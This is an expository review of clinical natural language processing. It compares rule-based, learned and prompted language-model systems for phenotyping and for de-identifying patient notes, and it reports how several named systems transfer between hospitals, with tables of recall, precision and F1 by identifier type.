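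Prompts are easier to update when the definition of the right answer changes. If a hospital decides that "afebrile" should count as a negated fever, the owner of a classifier has to relabel notes and retrain it, while someone using a prompt can add a sentence. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, researchers put the annotators' guidelines and some examples into a prompt for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Writing the prompt took about a day. For one of the two tasks, describing how a patient's disease behaves, writing the rules had taken about two months of full-time work, and the two approaches performed about equally well. On the other task, finding the age at diagnosis, GPT-4 found every case in the notes and the rules found 78%, but GPT-4's precision per patient was 0.11 lower.

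Another design uses the language model once, to write the rules. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, researchers had OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turn the written definitions of five conditions from a public library into database queries. The definition of acute kidney injury, for example, is based on a rise of at least 50% in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A person can check the resulting query line by line, and it always gives the same answer on the same data. This works because creatinine is a number in a table. If a fact exists only in a doctor's sentence, the query needs something to read that sentence, and the designer must again choose between a phrase list and a learned detector.

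However the hospital makes that choice, it needs some labelled notes of its own to check how well the result works. A prompt written in a day saves most of the work of building a detector, but checking it takes as much work as before. The researchers who wrote the GPT-4 prompt could report its recall because annotators had already reviewed the notes by hand.

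## Comparisons on removing patient identities

Hospitals must remove patients' identities from notes before sharing them with outside researchers. Of the common clinical text tasks, this de-identification is the closest to a safety constraint on an AI system, because the law sets the requirement and a missed name does far more harm than a needless deletion. The hospital can't take the name back once other people have copied the data. When researchers extract facts from notes, by contrast, they choose which facts they want, and missing a cough is about as bad as inventing one.

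*Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (Hartman, Howell and colleagues, 2020) describes Expert Determination, which HIPAA allows as an alternative to Safe Harbor's list. Under it, a specialist judges whether the remaining risk of identifying someone is very small. The paper cites an average recall of 81% for human readers, while its own learned system reached 97% to 99% when trained on notes from the collection it would process. The task is harder when a hospital has no labelled notes to train on.

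### Five tools on veterans' notes

Ferrández and colleagues tested that case on 225 notes from the US Veterans Health Administration, drawn from the 100 most common note types. Annotators marked 5,416 identifiers in them. Three of the tools were rule-based. HMS Scrubber, written for pathology reports, had about 50 patterns and a list of 101,000 names of people and places. MeDS had about 40 patterns and 280,000 personal names, and the MIT deid program had about 90 patterns and 96,000 names.

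The two learned tools, MIST and HIDE, had no name lists. Both use a conditional random field, a statistical method that considers the labels of neighbouring words when labelling each word. They relied on each word's spelling and capitalization and the few words on either side. The researchers trained them on 889 discharge summaries from the 2006 de-identification contest run by i2b2, the organization whose notes also appear in the negation comparison.

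These results are for every tool in its default configuration. The first three score columns use partial matching, which counts an identifier as caught if the tool marks even one character of it. The last column counts only identifiers that the tool covered completely.

| Tool | Kind | Recall | Precision | F2 | Recall, whole identifier covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Scrubber | Rules | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
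| MeDS | Rules | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| MIT deid | Rules | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| MIST | Learned | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| HIDE | Learned | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

On partial matches, the rules caught more identifiers and the learned tools raised fewer false alarms. No tool reached 90% recall and 80% precision, the threshold the researchers had set for existing software to be good enough. Ferrández and colleagues tested the tools only on notes they weren't built for, so we can't tell from the study how much their performance dropped on the new notes.

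### How many patients' names were left

The notes contained 206 patient names. Turning recall into a count of names gives a better idea of what a hospital would have released:

| Tool | Patient names missed entirely | Patient names not fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| HMS Scrubber | 35 | 89 |
| MeDS | 2 | 64 |
| MIT deid | 4 | 64 |
| MIST | 101 | 119 |
| HIDE | 95 | 103 |

MeDS missed two names entirely and left parts of about 62 others in the text, while MIST missed about half of all the names. If a note said "Johnson, Mary Ann" (an invented patient), deleting "Mary Ann" but leaving "Johnson" would count as a hit under the lenient rule and a miss under the strict one.

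Ferrández and colleagues regard partial matches as a hint of what a tool could do after adaptation, since a program that has found the right place may only need a wider pattern. The strict count is more useful to a hospital that plans to run the tool unchanged, because it is closer to what a reader of the released notes would see. Under strict matching, the rule-based tools lose most of their lead in recall across all identifiers, but they keep a clear lead on patient names, with recall of 0.57 to 0.69 against 0.42 to 0.50 for the learned tools.

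### Social security numbers and hospital units

The tools' scores also differ widely between types of identifier. Dates made up 47% of everything the annotators marked, so a tool's overall score depends heavily on how it handles dates. This table gives partial-match recall by type. For the last column, the researchers trained the learned tools on nine tenths of the veterans' notes and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every note had been tested.

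| Identifier | Cases | Rules, out of the box | Learned, out of the box | Learned, after local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 16 | 1.00 | 0.56–0.87 | 0.37–0.62 |
| Patient names | 206 | 0.83–0.99 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.51 |
| Phone numbers | 90 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.34–0.61 | 0.27–0.88 |
| Dates | 2,547 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.93–0.94 |
| States and countries | 161 | 0.45–0.85 | 0.14–0.22 | 0.58–0.71 |
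| Names of hospital units | 1,453 | 0.12–0.51 | 0.09 | 0.55–0.61 |

All three rule-based tools caught every social security number. The format is rigid and national, so a pattern from one American hospital works in another. Names of hospital units have no such standard format. The veterans' notes were full of abbreviations such as "MH" for mental health and "ECF" for extended care facility, and all five tools missed every instance of those two.

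Part of that failure reflects disagreement about what should be removed. The annotators counted "the clinic" and "ER" as identifiers, and Ferrández and colleagues concede that other people might not. A tool that was never meant to delete "ER" gets a low score here without having become worse at its job. The same applies to some of the partial dates, which the veterans' system stamps in the form "Jan 09, 2000@07:54:32". The annotators wanted the time removed as well. All three rule-based tools caught part of this string, while the learned tools missed it until they had local training.

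Local training raised the learned tools' overall recall from 0.46 and 0.49 to 0.70 and 0.76, and the better one reached an F2 of 0.79, well above any rule-based tool. Almost all of the gain came from identifier types with many examples, especially dates and hospital units. Recall on patient names did not improve, and recall on social security numbers fell, although with 16 cases that means three or four more misses. So a hospital that chose by overall F2 would have picked a tool that missed about 100 of 206 patient names.

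Nobody edited the rules for the veterans' notes, so the study does not compare the two kinds of system after equal adaptation. Ferrández and colleagues ask whether adapting rules would take less time and effort than labelling notes, but leave the question to future research.

The learned tools may also have been trained on unusually poor data. The organizers of the 2006 contest had replaced the real names with invented ones, and Hartman and colleagues quote examples such as "DALEJESC, OIE" from which a model can learn little about what names look like. They trained the same neural network on different collections and tested how many names it caught elsewhere. After training on the 2006 summaries, recall on five other collections ranged from 54% to 86%. After training on a 2014 i2b2 collection with more realistic names, recall was between 92% and 96% on four collections and 87.5% on the 2006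 summaries. Some of the weakness that Ferrández and colleagues measured therefore probably came from the training notes. Training on the veterans' own notes did not fix the problem either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### A Dutch rule-based system in new care settings

A Dutch comparison found the opposite. In *Comparing Rule-based, Feature-based and Deep Neural Methods for De-identification*, Trienes and colleagues (2020) tested DEDUCE, a rule-based program that its developers had validated on 400 psychiatric notes and treatment plans from one Dutch hospital. The test records came from 1,260 patients at nine institutions providing elderly, mental health or disability care. European privacy law has no equivalent of the American Safe Harbor list of identifiers, so the researchers adapted that list.

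On records from nine institutions, the rule-based system DEDUCE had a recall of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.66. A neural network trained on records from the same institutions had a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.89. The comparison favored the network, because the researchers had adapted DEDUCE only by adding a list of 1,200 institutions and adjusting the output format.

A fairer test put every system on unfamiliar notes. The researchers trained the learned systems on one sector of care, which covers three institutions, and tested them on the other two sectors. One learned system was a conditional random field with hand-designed inputs, similar in kind to MIST and HIDE. The other was the neural network, which starts from word representations that another training run has already derived from large amounts of ordinary text. These are the F1 scores:

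| System | Trained on elderly care | Trained on disabled care | Trained on mental care |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEDUCE (rules, no training) | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.675 |
| Conditional random field | 0.414 | 0.697 | 0.719 |
| Neural network | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.839 |

DEDUCE's scores differ between the columns only because the test notes differ. The neural network beat it by 9 to 21 points. The conditional random field also learned from examples, but it scored 27 points below DEDUCE's rules when it had trained on elderly care notes.

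The network also did worse on notes from a type of care it was not trained on. After training on disabled care, it scored 0.919 on other disabled care notes and 0.698 on elderly care notes, a transfer drop of 22 points. Most of that drop reflects how hard the elderly care notes are. A network trained on elderly care scored only 0.746 on them, so the target drop is only 5 points. In the reverse direction, the network trained on elderly care scored 0.796 on disabled care notes, above its home score but 12 points below the local model. If Trienes and colleagues had published only transfer drops, readers would have overestimated the loss in the first direction and missed it in the second.

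DEDUCE failed mainly on a few types of identifier. It caught 81% of names, 81% of phone and fax numbers and 90% of email addresses, but only 44% of dates and 6% of named places such as hospitals and care homes, even with the added list of institutions. It found no initials or identification numbers. The locally trained network caught 96% of names and 66% of named places. Trienes and colleagues suggest that rules can still serve as a "safety net" for names, phone numbers and email addresses, the details most likely to reveal a person directly.

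Their paper also gives one of the few estimates of how long local labelling takes. Twelve annotators, none of them medical experts, needed 77 hours in total to mark all 1,260 records twice. Both learned systems outperformed DEDUCE with only a tenth of the training sentences, or roughly six hours of that work, plus the time one researcher spent settling disagreements. Nobody spent six hours rewriting DEDUCE's rules, so there is no figure for how well it would do with similar effort.

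Several differences could explain why rules did better on patient names in the veterans' notes and worse in the Dutch records. The Dutch network used knowledge from outside its training notes, and the American rule-based tools did the same through their name lists, but MIST and HIDE had no such source. The scoring also differed. Trienes and colleagues required an exact match of boundaries and type. The rule-based tools in the veterans' study scored close to zero under exact matching, partly because they deleted "Dr." along with the name. Trienes and colleagues avoided that penalty by stripping titles from DEDUCE's output, but exact matching still favours a system that has learned the annotators' habits.

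### Six tools on four collections

A general advantage for either kind of system should show in a wider comparison. Heider and Meystre's *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* (2024) compared six freely available tools, each as its developers had released it, on four collections of English notes. Three came from the i2b2 contests and a successor contest, all with notes from Partners HealthCare in Boston. The fourth came from the researchers' own institution, the Medical University of South Carolina.

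No tool was best across all collections and types of identifier, and rule-based and learned tools were mixed in the ranking. Average recall on names was 95.9% for CliniDeID, which users can retrain, and 88.1% for the National Library of Medicine's Scrubber, which has dictionaries that users can edit. The neural network NeuroNER had 84.1% and the learned tool MIST had 66.9%. The lowest recall was 48.8%, for deid, the MIT program that had missed only four patient names in the veterans' notes.

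The strict scoring rule helps explain deid's reversal. Heider and Meystre scored names under this rule, which requires complete coverage, and they note that deid did much better on names when partial overlap was enough. In the veterans' notes, too, its recall on patient names fell from 0.98 to 0.69 under the strict rule. Scores for both deid and MIST varied more between collections than those of most other systems, so both rule-based and learned systems could be unstable.

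Whether a tool tends to remove too much text or too little seems to depend on what its developers wanted. CliniDeID and the mainly rule-based Philter had higher recall than precision. Precision exceeded recall by 17 points for Deid, which is also rule-based, and by 20 points for MIST.

The ranking should be treated with caution because CliniDeID was once a commercial product, which Heider and Meystre list as a conflict of interest, and because three of the four collections come from a single hospital group. An average over all names can also hide that some tools miss names of certain origins more often than others. The organizers of one collection de-identified 1,000 psychiatric notes before sharing them, but the collection has since gone out of circulation because of privacy concerns, which shows how difficult the task is.

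### Which identifiers transfer

Studies that move a single trained model to a new hospital show more clearly where the losses occur. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, trained a neural network on the 2014 i2b2 notes from Boston and tested it on notes from the University of Florida's hospitals. Its F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.857. Further training on 233 Florida notes raised it to 0.929, slightly above the 0.920 of a network trained only on Florida notes. After the further training, the network caught 98% of dates but still only 50% of institution names and 42% of cities.

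Hartman and colleagues found the same weakness when they moved a network from the 2014 i2b2 notes to a set of nursing notes. The network missed 441 identifiers, of which 272 were locations, mostly expressions such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit) and "cath lab" that the i2b2 notes don't contain. Recall rose from 77% to 89% when locations were excluded.

An average over all identifiers can hide this almost completely. Prakash, Attias and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training*, tested an existing transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on radiology reports from Stanford University. Its overall F1 was 0.993, but dates and identification numbers made up 89% of what it had to find, and it handled both almost perfectly. Its F1 was 0.265 on hospital names and 0.306 on patient names.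 The patient-name score was low mainly because of false alarms. The model caught 82% of the words in patients' names, but about four of every five words it flagged as patient names were wrong. It found only 17% of the names of vendors and software products.

Retraining on Stanford reports raised F1 to 0.885 for hospitals and 0.832 for patients, but raised the overall score only from 0.993 to 0.996. Scores on a set of University of Pennsylvania reports stayed about the same. The comparison probably favors the older model, because clinicians made the Stanford labels by correcting that model's output.

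Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent breakdown by identifier type in *SHIELD*. They trained a small transformer, DeBERTa v3, on about 13,000 Stanford notes and tested it on a varied set of 1,381 other Stanford notes and on the 2014 i2b2 collection from Boston. The scores are recall, with an identifier counted as caught if the model flags at least 80% of its characters.

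| Identifier | Stanford (home) | Boston (away) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' names | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Dates | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9 |
| Patients' names | 0.88 | 0.79 | 9 |
| Identification numbers | 0.90 | 0.64 | 26 |
| Phone numbers | 0.85 | 0.56 | 29 |
| Places and addresses | 0.55 | 0.26 | 29 |
| Hospital names | 0.79 | 0.39 | 40 |

Dates transferred fairly well and hospital names did not, probably because people everywhere write dates in a limited number of ways, while the names of hospitals and clinics differ from place to place. Posada and colleagues conclude that dates, identification numbers and phone numbers all transfer reliably, but their own Boston results don't support this for identification numbers or phone numbers. On a set of radiology reports, the model did catch 96% of identification numbers and 99% of phone numbers. Another Stanford group assembled those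 reports, though, so the numbers may well have had familiar formats.

The counting method matters here as much as it did with the veterans' notes. Posada and colleagues also scored the model on tokens, the short pieces into which it splits text. By that measure, recall in Boston was 0.81 for phone numbers and 0.73 for hospital names, so the model had often found only part of an identifier. The clearest example is ages, where the model caught 1% of those in the Boston notes by the usual measure but 86% of their tokens. Posada and colleagues attribute the 1% score to a difference in how the two collections define the label.

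Models also differ in how well they catch hospital names. An older model trained only on radiology reports caught 87% of those in the Boston notes, while DeBERTa caught 39%, but 41% of what the older model flagged as hospitals was something else. The older model caught only a quarter of the doctors' names. The breadth of the training notes therefore seems to affect which types of identifier transfer, and an average across learned systems would hide that.

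The identifier types that transfer badly pose different levels of privacy risk. Heider and Meystre rank patient names as more revealing than doctors' names, and doctors' names as more revealing than hospital names. A leftover "MICU" reveals little about who the patient is, but a leftover record number can point to a single person, and record numbers are among the types whose format changes from one hospital to the next.

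### Local repair at a British hospital group

In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) compared nine models on 3,650 records from a hospital group in Oxford, England, most of them reports on scans and tissue samples. Microsoft's commercial de-identification service had the highest F1, 0.939, without any local adaptation. It found 95.0% of the identifiers, while a single clinician working by hand found 98.6%.

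As delivered, AnonCAT, a British de-identification model, caught 98% of names but only 24% of phone numbers, because it did not recognize the hospital's internal extensions and pager numbers. Two American models built on the i2b2 notes caught 96% and 99% of the same phone numbers. Learned systems can therefore differ widely in how well they transfer, even on identifiers with a simple structure.

The researchers then trained AnonCAT further on 365 local records and extended its list of things to remove. Recall on phone numbers rose from 0.236 to 0.987, and recall on identification numbers such as medical record numbers rose from 0.528 to 0.911, but recall on names fell from 0.981 to 0.785. Kuo and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Almost all the names belonged to staff, and the 31 patient names were too few to score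 separately.

Adding a pattern to a rule list to catch the extensions would not have made it miss any names it had caught before. Retraining doesn't always make a model forget, since the retrained radiology model of Prakash and colleagues kept its scores on the Pennsylvania reports. But to find out, a hospital needs to test every type of identifier again after retraining, including those that had given no trouble.

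Kuo and colleagues also tested five general language models, giving them a written instruction and up to ten worked examples. The best, an early 2024 version of GPT-4, had an F1 of 0.949 on tissue reports, which follow a template, and 0.672 on free-form reports of bone and joint X-rays. The smaller models often deleted diagnoses along with names. Gemma-7b, a small open model from Google, also added invented medical history to the records, which a rule that only deletes words cannot do.

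All of these models are now out of date, and newer ones do better. Posada and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on Stanford notes with only a prompt. It caught 95% of the 1,031 patient names, missing about 50. It also caught 91% of hospital names, but half of what it flagged as hospital names were not hospital names. No model in that test found more than 66% of places and addresses. A language model drafted the reference labels and human reviewers then checked them, which may have slightly favoured the language models.

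Results for the same product can differ widely between papers. Prakash and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.747 for Microsoft's service on American radiology reports, compared with 0.939 in Oxford. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in performance, but Prakash and colleagues took their reference labels from their own model and had to match Microsoft's categories to theirs by hand.

### Combining rules and trained models

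Many developers combine rules with trained models because the two tend to miss different things. Ferrández and colleagues drew that conclusion from the veterans' notes and planned a tool in which rules would first flag every possible identifier, to get high recall, and a trained model would then discard the false alarms.

A rule can also repair a trained model when it is used on a different kind of note. Hartman and colleagues trained a network on discharge notes from an intensive care collection and tested it on radiology notes from the same collection, where its recall was 65.7%. Of the 597 misses, 577 were the seven-digit record number at the top of each note, an error a reader would notice within minutes. Adding one rule for that number raised recall to 99.4%, as good as a fully customized system. The researchers wrote the rule after seeing the errors in the test notes, but it is simple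 enough that it should work equally well on other notes with the same header.

Yang and colleagues gave their network extra inputs for the form and grammatical role of each word, then added the results of looking each word up in lists of cities, zip codes and names, including names from the Florida hospitals. Recall in Florida rose from 0.827 to 0.851 with the word features and to 0.871 with the lists. Further training on labelled Florida notes raised it to 0.911, a larger gain than the lists gave.

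The Mayo Clinic's de-identification system has come closest to moving to another hospital system without losing accuracy. It combines several transformer networks with text patterns and other hand-written rules. With networks trained only on Mayo notes, it had a recall of 0.989 on 15,716 notes from Duke University Health System, compared with 0.995 at the Mayo Clinic. The developers then added dictionaries, drawn from Duke's own records, of clinics, doctors, addresses, and each patient's name and record numbers. Recall rose to 0.996, or about 4 missed identifiers per 1,000 instead of 11, and precision did not fall.

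The dictionaries and the networks compensate for each other's weaknesses. A list that contains "Max", "Will" and "Green" would cause the system to delete ordinary words, so the developers dropped any name that occurs more than a million times in a large body of scientific text. This also removed "John" and "Mike", but the networks reliably detect common names. The lists matter most for rare names, which may be missing from a network's training data. Another dictionary holds medical terms that look like names, such as the "Bruce protocol", an exercise test, and prevents the system from deleting them. This dictionary raised precision at Duke from 0.971 to 0.982.

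This form of repair needs no labelled notes, because a hospital already has lists of its patients, staff and clinics. The Duke team still needed labelled notes to check that it had worked. The lists would also miss people the hospital has no record of, such as a neighbour named in a nurse's note.

Rules can also enter a learned system through its training labels. Hartman and colleagues used intensive care notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection whose makers had removed identifiers with the rule-based MIT deid program. Hartman's group corrected the false alarms that its annotators could detect and replaced the program's placeholders with realistic invented details. Its network therefore learned partly to reproduce the rules' decisions. When the group trained a network on the discharge notes and tested it on heart scan reports from the same collection, recall was 99.7%. The reference answers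 came from the same program, so that score partly measures agreement with the rules, and missing a name that the rules had overlooked would not lower it.

Posada and colleagues did something similar with a prompt in place of rules. Sending all of Stanford's notes through a commercial language model would have cost an estimated $694,000, and hospitals often can't send patient data to outside services. So they had Gemini 2.5 Flash label about 13,000 notes according to written instructions, and trained the small DeBERTa model on those labels. The small model runs inside the hospital, but its recall was significantly lower than Gemini's for eight of the nine types of identifier. Anyone at the hospital could rewrite the instructions, but the small model wouldn't change until someone relabelled the notes and retrained it.

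## Reports from hospitals that adopted another hospital's system

The Mayo Clinic's de-identification system kept most of its accuracy at Duke. Other hospitals have also borrowed software and published the results. Most of these studies follow only one system, so they don't show whether rules or a trained model would have coped better. They usually cover one to three new sites, all with research staff who were willing to install the program and check its output. Hospitals that gave up early had little to publish, so the record probably makes borrowed systems look better than they are. The studies are useful for their detail, because they identify the phrase, heading or punctuation mark behind an error, and some record what it took to fix it.

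### The Mayo Clinic's asthma rules

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic wrote rules to determine from a child's records whether the child meets a fixed set of asthma criteria. They then moved the rules to Sanford Children's Hospital, which is in another state and uses different record software, and compared 298 children from each hospital.

Later papers describe the system's move from the Mayo Clinic to Sanford in opposite ways. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms* that performance dropped significantly because the two hospitals document care differently. *Early Identification of Childhood Asthma* cites the move as a demonstration of portability. The original results support both descriptions. F1 was 0.937 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.813 at Sanford before any changes, then rose to 0.908 at Sanford after the researchers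 refined the rules.

The researchers adapted the rules on half of a group of 595 Sanford children and tested them on the other half. The figures quoted as proof of portability, a precision of 89% and a negative predictive value of 97%, come from that test. Negative predictive value is the share of children cleared by the rules who don't have asthma. The rules flagged 74 children and a human reviewer found 72, with 66 on both lists. The 97% is less impressive than it looks because only about a quarter of these children had asthma, so a program that never flagged anyone would have a negative predictive value of 76%.

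The asthma rules could therefore be repaired, but without changes they did not work equally well at both hospitals. To find out why, the researchers compared the two hospitals' notes on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The overall vocabulary scored 0.669, while the asthma-related concepts scored 0.971. Doctors at both hospitals recorded the same facts about asthma but used different words and different types of note, a difference that can be fixed by editing lists.

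The system seems to have lost little accuracy when applied to different patients at its home site. *Application of a natural language processing algorithm to early asthma ascertainment* (2025) tested it on 1,898 adults in Minnesota. It identified 89 of the 97 who had asthma and wrongly flagged nine others. All the adults lived in one county with limited racial diversity, so the result shows little about changes other than age.

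### Pneumonia rules in Utah

Chapman, Peterson and colleagues (2022), in *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system*, wrote 782 rules that decide whether a note diagnoses pneumonia. They developed the rules on notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and tested them at the University of Utah, first unchanged and then with 34 rules added. These are the F1 scores, on 100 notes of each type at each site:

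| Type of note | VA (home) | Utah, out of the box | Utah, 34 rules added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department notes | 87.1 | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| Chest imaging reports | 82.0 | 87.9 | 93.1 |
| Discharge summaries | 90.1 | 76.8 | 83.4 |

Two of the three scores rose after the move, but they could have risen without the rules handling Utah's notes any better. About 44% of the chest imaging reports from Utah were positive, compared with 29% at the VA. Precision rises with the share of positives, and this difference is large enough to account for the whole gain in precision on these reports, from 71% to 80%.

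Precision on discharge summaries fell from 88% to 66% because of the way Utah's doctors write them. Their "Hospital Course" section is long and recounts what the team suspected along the way, and the rules treated these early suspicions as final diagnoses. Most of the 34 added rules were section headings that the VA notes had not contained, such as "Patient Active Problem List Diagnosis". Across all three types of note, the added rules removed 16 of 47 errors and caused no new ones. But precision on discharge summaries recovered only to 75%, because a list of rules can't easily capture the difference between a suspected diagnosis and a final one, even when the missing headings are added.

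The rules already distinguished between types of note in cases where the developers had foreseen a problem. In an emergency note, "rule out pneumonia" means the doctor thinks pneumonia likely enough to investigate, so the rules counted it as a possible diagnosis. In a chest imaging report, the same words give the reason for the scan, so the rules ignored them.

The researchers also trained a BERT model on the VA notes. It scored lower than the rules on all three types, with F1 between 60 and 81. They had no graphics processors and could not pretrain the model on VA text, so it was a weak comparison even at the VA. They tested it only there, so the study has no evidence on how it would have transferred to other hospitals.

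### Hip replacement rules at Michigan and Iowa

In *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms*, Han, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested a set of Mayo Clinic rules at Michigan Medicine and the University of Iowa. The rules extract facts from surgeons' notes on hip replacements, including the approach (the side from which the surgeon reaches the joint) and the fixation (whether cement holds the implant in place). In Michigan, the unedited rules were 96.6% accurate on approach and 95.7% on fixation, compared with 99.2% and 90.7% at the Mayo Clinic. Local edits raised the Michigan scores to 99% and 98%.

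These scores are high partly because one answer is far more common than the others. In the Iowa test, the rules correctly classified the 49 operations that used no cement and misclassified the only "hybrid" operation, in which the surgeon cements just one part of the implant. A program that labeled every operation "uncemented" would also score 98%, and the Mayo rules use that label whenever a note doesn't mention cement. The Michigan test is more informative because it included 30 hybrid operations. The rules identified 23 of them before the edits and 26 afterwards.

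Some of the failures involved single words. "Femur" was missing from the list of terms for the implant's stem, and the program read "non cement stem" as evidence of cement. It also discarded "posterior THA precautions" (THA is total hip arthroplasty, or hip replacement) because its rules for judging context came from ConText, which treats "precautions" as a sign of uncertainty. In Michigan's notes, though, the full phrase reliably indicated a posterior approach.

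Han and colleagues changed the rules to suit Michigan but did not know whether the changes would harm accuracy at the Mayo Clinic. They propose that experts from all the sites decide which edits go into the shared version and which stay local.

The rules also don't check that a note describes a hip replacement. When the researchers ran them on notes from 523 keyhole hip operations, which do not have an approach in this sense, the rules assigned an approach to 58 of them. A hospital therefore has to filter its notes before using the rules, a requirement that isn't apparent from the word lists.

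### Heart scan rules without any repair

The clearest record of how rules break comes from a study that deliberately left them alone. Adekkanattu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Portability of an NLP System for Processing Echocardiograms*, took a VA program that extracts 27 measurements and findings from reports on heart ultrasound scans. They ran it unmodified at three medical centres and on reports from MIMIC-III, the public intensive care collection. Installation took less than a day at each centre. The scores then varied from perfect to zero. These are F1 scores, in percent, for some of the items, based on samples of 200 reports:

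| Item | Weill Cornell | Mayo Clinic | Northwestern | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking aortic valve | 98 | 90 | 95 | 93 |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 94 | 49 | 96 | 90 |
| Ejection fraction (share of blood pumped out per beat) | 99 | 71 | 99 | 95 |
| Width of left ventricle when full | 100 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| Area of mitral valve opening | 11 | – | 48 | – |

Only two of the 24 items that the researchers evaluated scored above 90 everywhere.

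At the Mayo Clinic, the program missed 45% of the ejection fractions. About half of those misses occurred because the Mayo reports used a semicolon, as in "ejection fraction; 65%", and the program's rules were written for a colon. Accepting a semicolon would have raised recall from 55% to about 77%. Mayo doctors also often wrote "sclerosis without stenosis", which matched none of the program's patterns. That phrase accounted for 47% of the missed findings on narrowing of the aortic valve and 58% of those on the mitral valve.

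At Weill Cornell, the reports printed the normal range after each measurement. If a technician had not measured the mitral valve, the line contained only the range, as in "Mitral Valve Area > 3 cm2", and the program extracted the 3 as the patient's value. This happened in 94% of the reports. In some reports, the program also matched "ava", the abbreviation for aortic valve area, to the first letters of "available".

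These errors are all easy to understand in hindsight, but the developers could hardly have predicted them by reading their own rules, which were correct for the reports they had seen. Although the VA documents came from thousands of places of care, the program still could not handle Mayo's tables or semicolons.

The researchers did not try to fix the program, though they expected that adding each site's terms to its dictionary would help a lot. Its measured performance may be slightly too high, because the reviewers who produced the reference answers worked from the program's output when they checked each report.

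Wheater, Mair and colleagues (2019), in *A validated natural language processing algorithm for brain imaging phenotypes*, developed rules on brain scan reports from a register of stroke patients in Edinburgh. They then adapted the rules for Tayside, another Scottish health region, where the reports covered all kinds of patients. They used 362 Tayside reports to add unfamiliar terms and teach the program contexts such as "Exclude subdural bleed", where the writer is asking about a bleed, not reporting one.

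On 700 further Tayside reports, the repaired rules had recall and precision of at least 97% for brain shrinkage and for disease of the brain's small vessels. They caught 96% of strokes caused by bleeding, but only 72% of their flags for these strokes were correct. There were only 24 such strokes, so a few false alarms were enough to lower precision. On some categories, the experts agreed less in Tayside than in Edinburgh. Their agreement on miscellaneous brain tumours was 0.98 in Edinburgh and 0.39 in Tayside, so some of the remaining errors may be disputes about the right answer.

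### A trained model for breast cancer notes

Zhou and colleagues carried out a comparable move with learned systems. They trained models at the University of Minnesota to find eight facts about breast cancer, such as tumour size and stage, and tested them on notes from the Mayo Clinic. CancerBERT, their main model, is a version of BERT that they had adapted to cancer notes. The two older models were a conditional random field, the method behind the de-identification tools MIST and HIDE, and a small neural network that processes words in sequence. These are the F1 scores on the Mayo notes:

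| Model | Trained in Minnesota only | Trained further on Mayo notes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional random field | 0.803 | 0.883 |
| Small neural network | 0.785 | 0.893 |
| CancerBERT | 0.864 | 0.925 |

A CancerBERT model developed entirely on Mayo data scored 0.932. The Minnesota model therefore scored about 7 points lower at Mayo, and further training it on roughly 110 labelled Mayo documents recovered 6 of those points. As in the Dutch de-identification results, the learned model that transferred best was the one already trained on a large body of text.

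The further training did not improve every score. CancerBERT's score for tumour location fell from 0.709 to 0.601 when only exact matches counted, although it rose slightly when partial overlap also counted.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on memorized terms by replacing the cancer terms in the Minnesota test notes with terms that occurred only in the Mayo notes. CancerBERT scored 0.616 on the altered notes, the conditional random field 0.354 and the small network 0.210. The test is harsher than a real move between the two hospitals, which share most of their cancer vocabulary. As in the asthma study, the words for the target facts were much more alike (a similarity of 0.91) than the notes as a whole (0.54). Still, the results show that trained models too can depend on something close to a word list, and that some could go beyond it more than others.

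### Two influenza systems that changed places

Testing how well a system transfers in only one direction can be misleading. Groups at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah each built a system to detect influenza from emergency department notes. Ye, Wagner and colleagues (2017) tested both systems at both places in *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems*.

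In both systems, a hand-written parser looks for 79 findings, such as cough or fever, and marks them as present or absent. A trained classifier then uses the findings to estimate the probability of influenza. The two teams worked from the same list of findings but were not allowed to communicate, and each saw only its own hospital's notes.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen influenza patient above a randomly chosen other patient. Random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike F1, AUC does not depend on how rare a disease is, so these figures are not comparable with F1 scores.

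| | Pittsburgh notes | Utah notes |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh system | 0.95 (home) | 0.94 |
| Utah system | 0.87 | 0.93 (home) |

The Pittsburgh system lost almost nothing in Utah and matched the local system there, while the Utah system lost six points in Pittsburgh. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how the parsers apply their rules. The Utah parser divides a note into sections and applies different rules to each, while the Pittsburgh parser mostly applies its rules to the whole note. The Utah parser found only 53% of the findings in Pittsburgh's notes, probably because the headings differed from Utah's and many of the section rules never applied. Unrecognized headings were also the most common source of error for the pneumonia rules. Rules that depend on a note's layout are more precise in principle, but they can fail when the layout changes.

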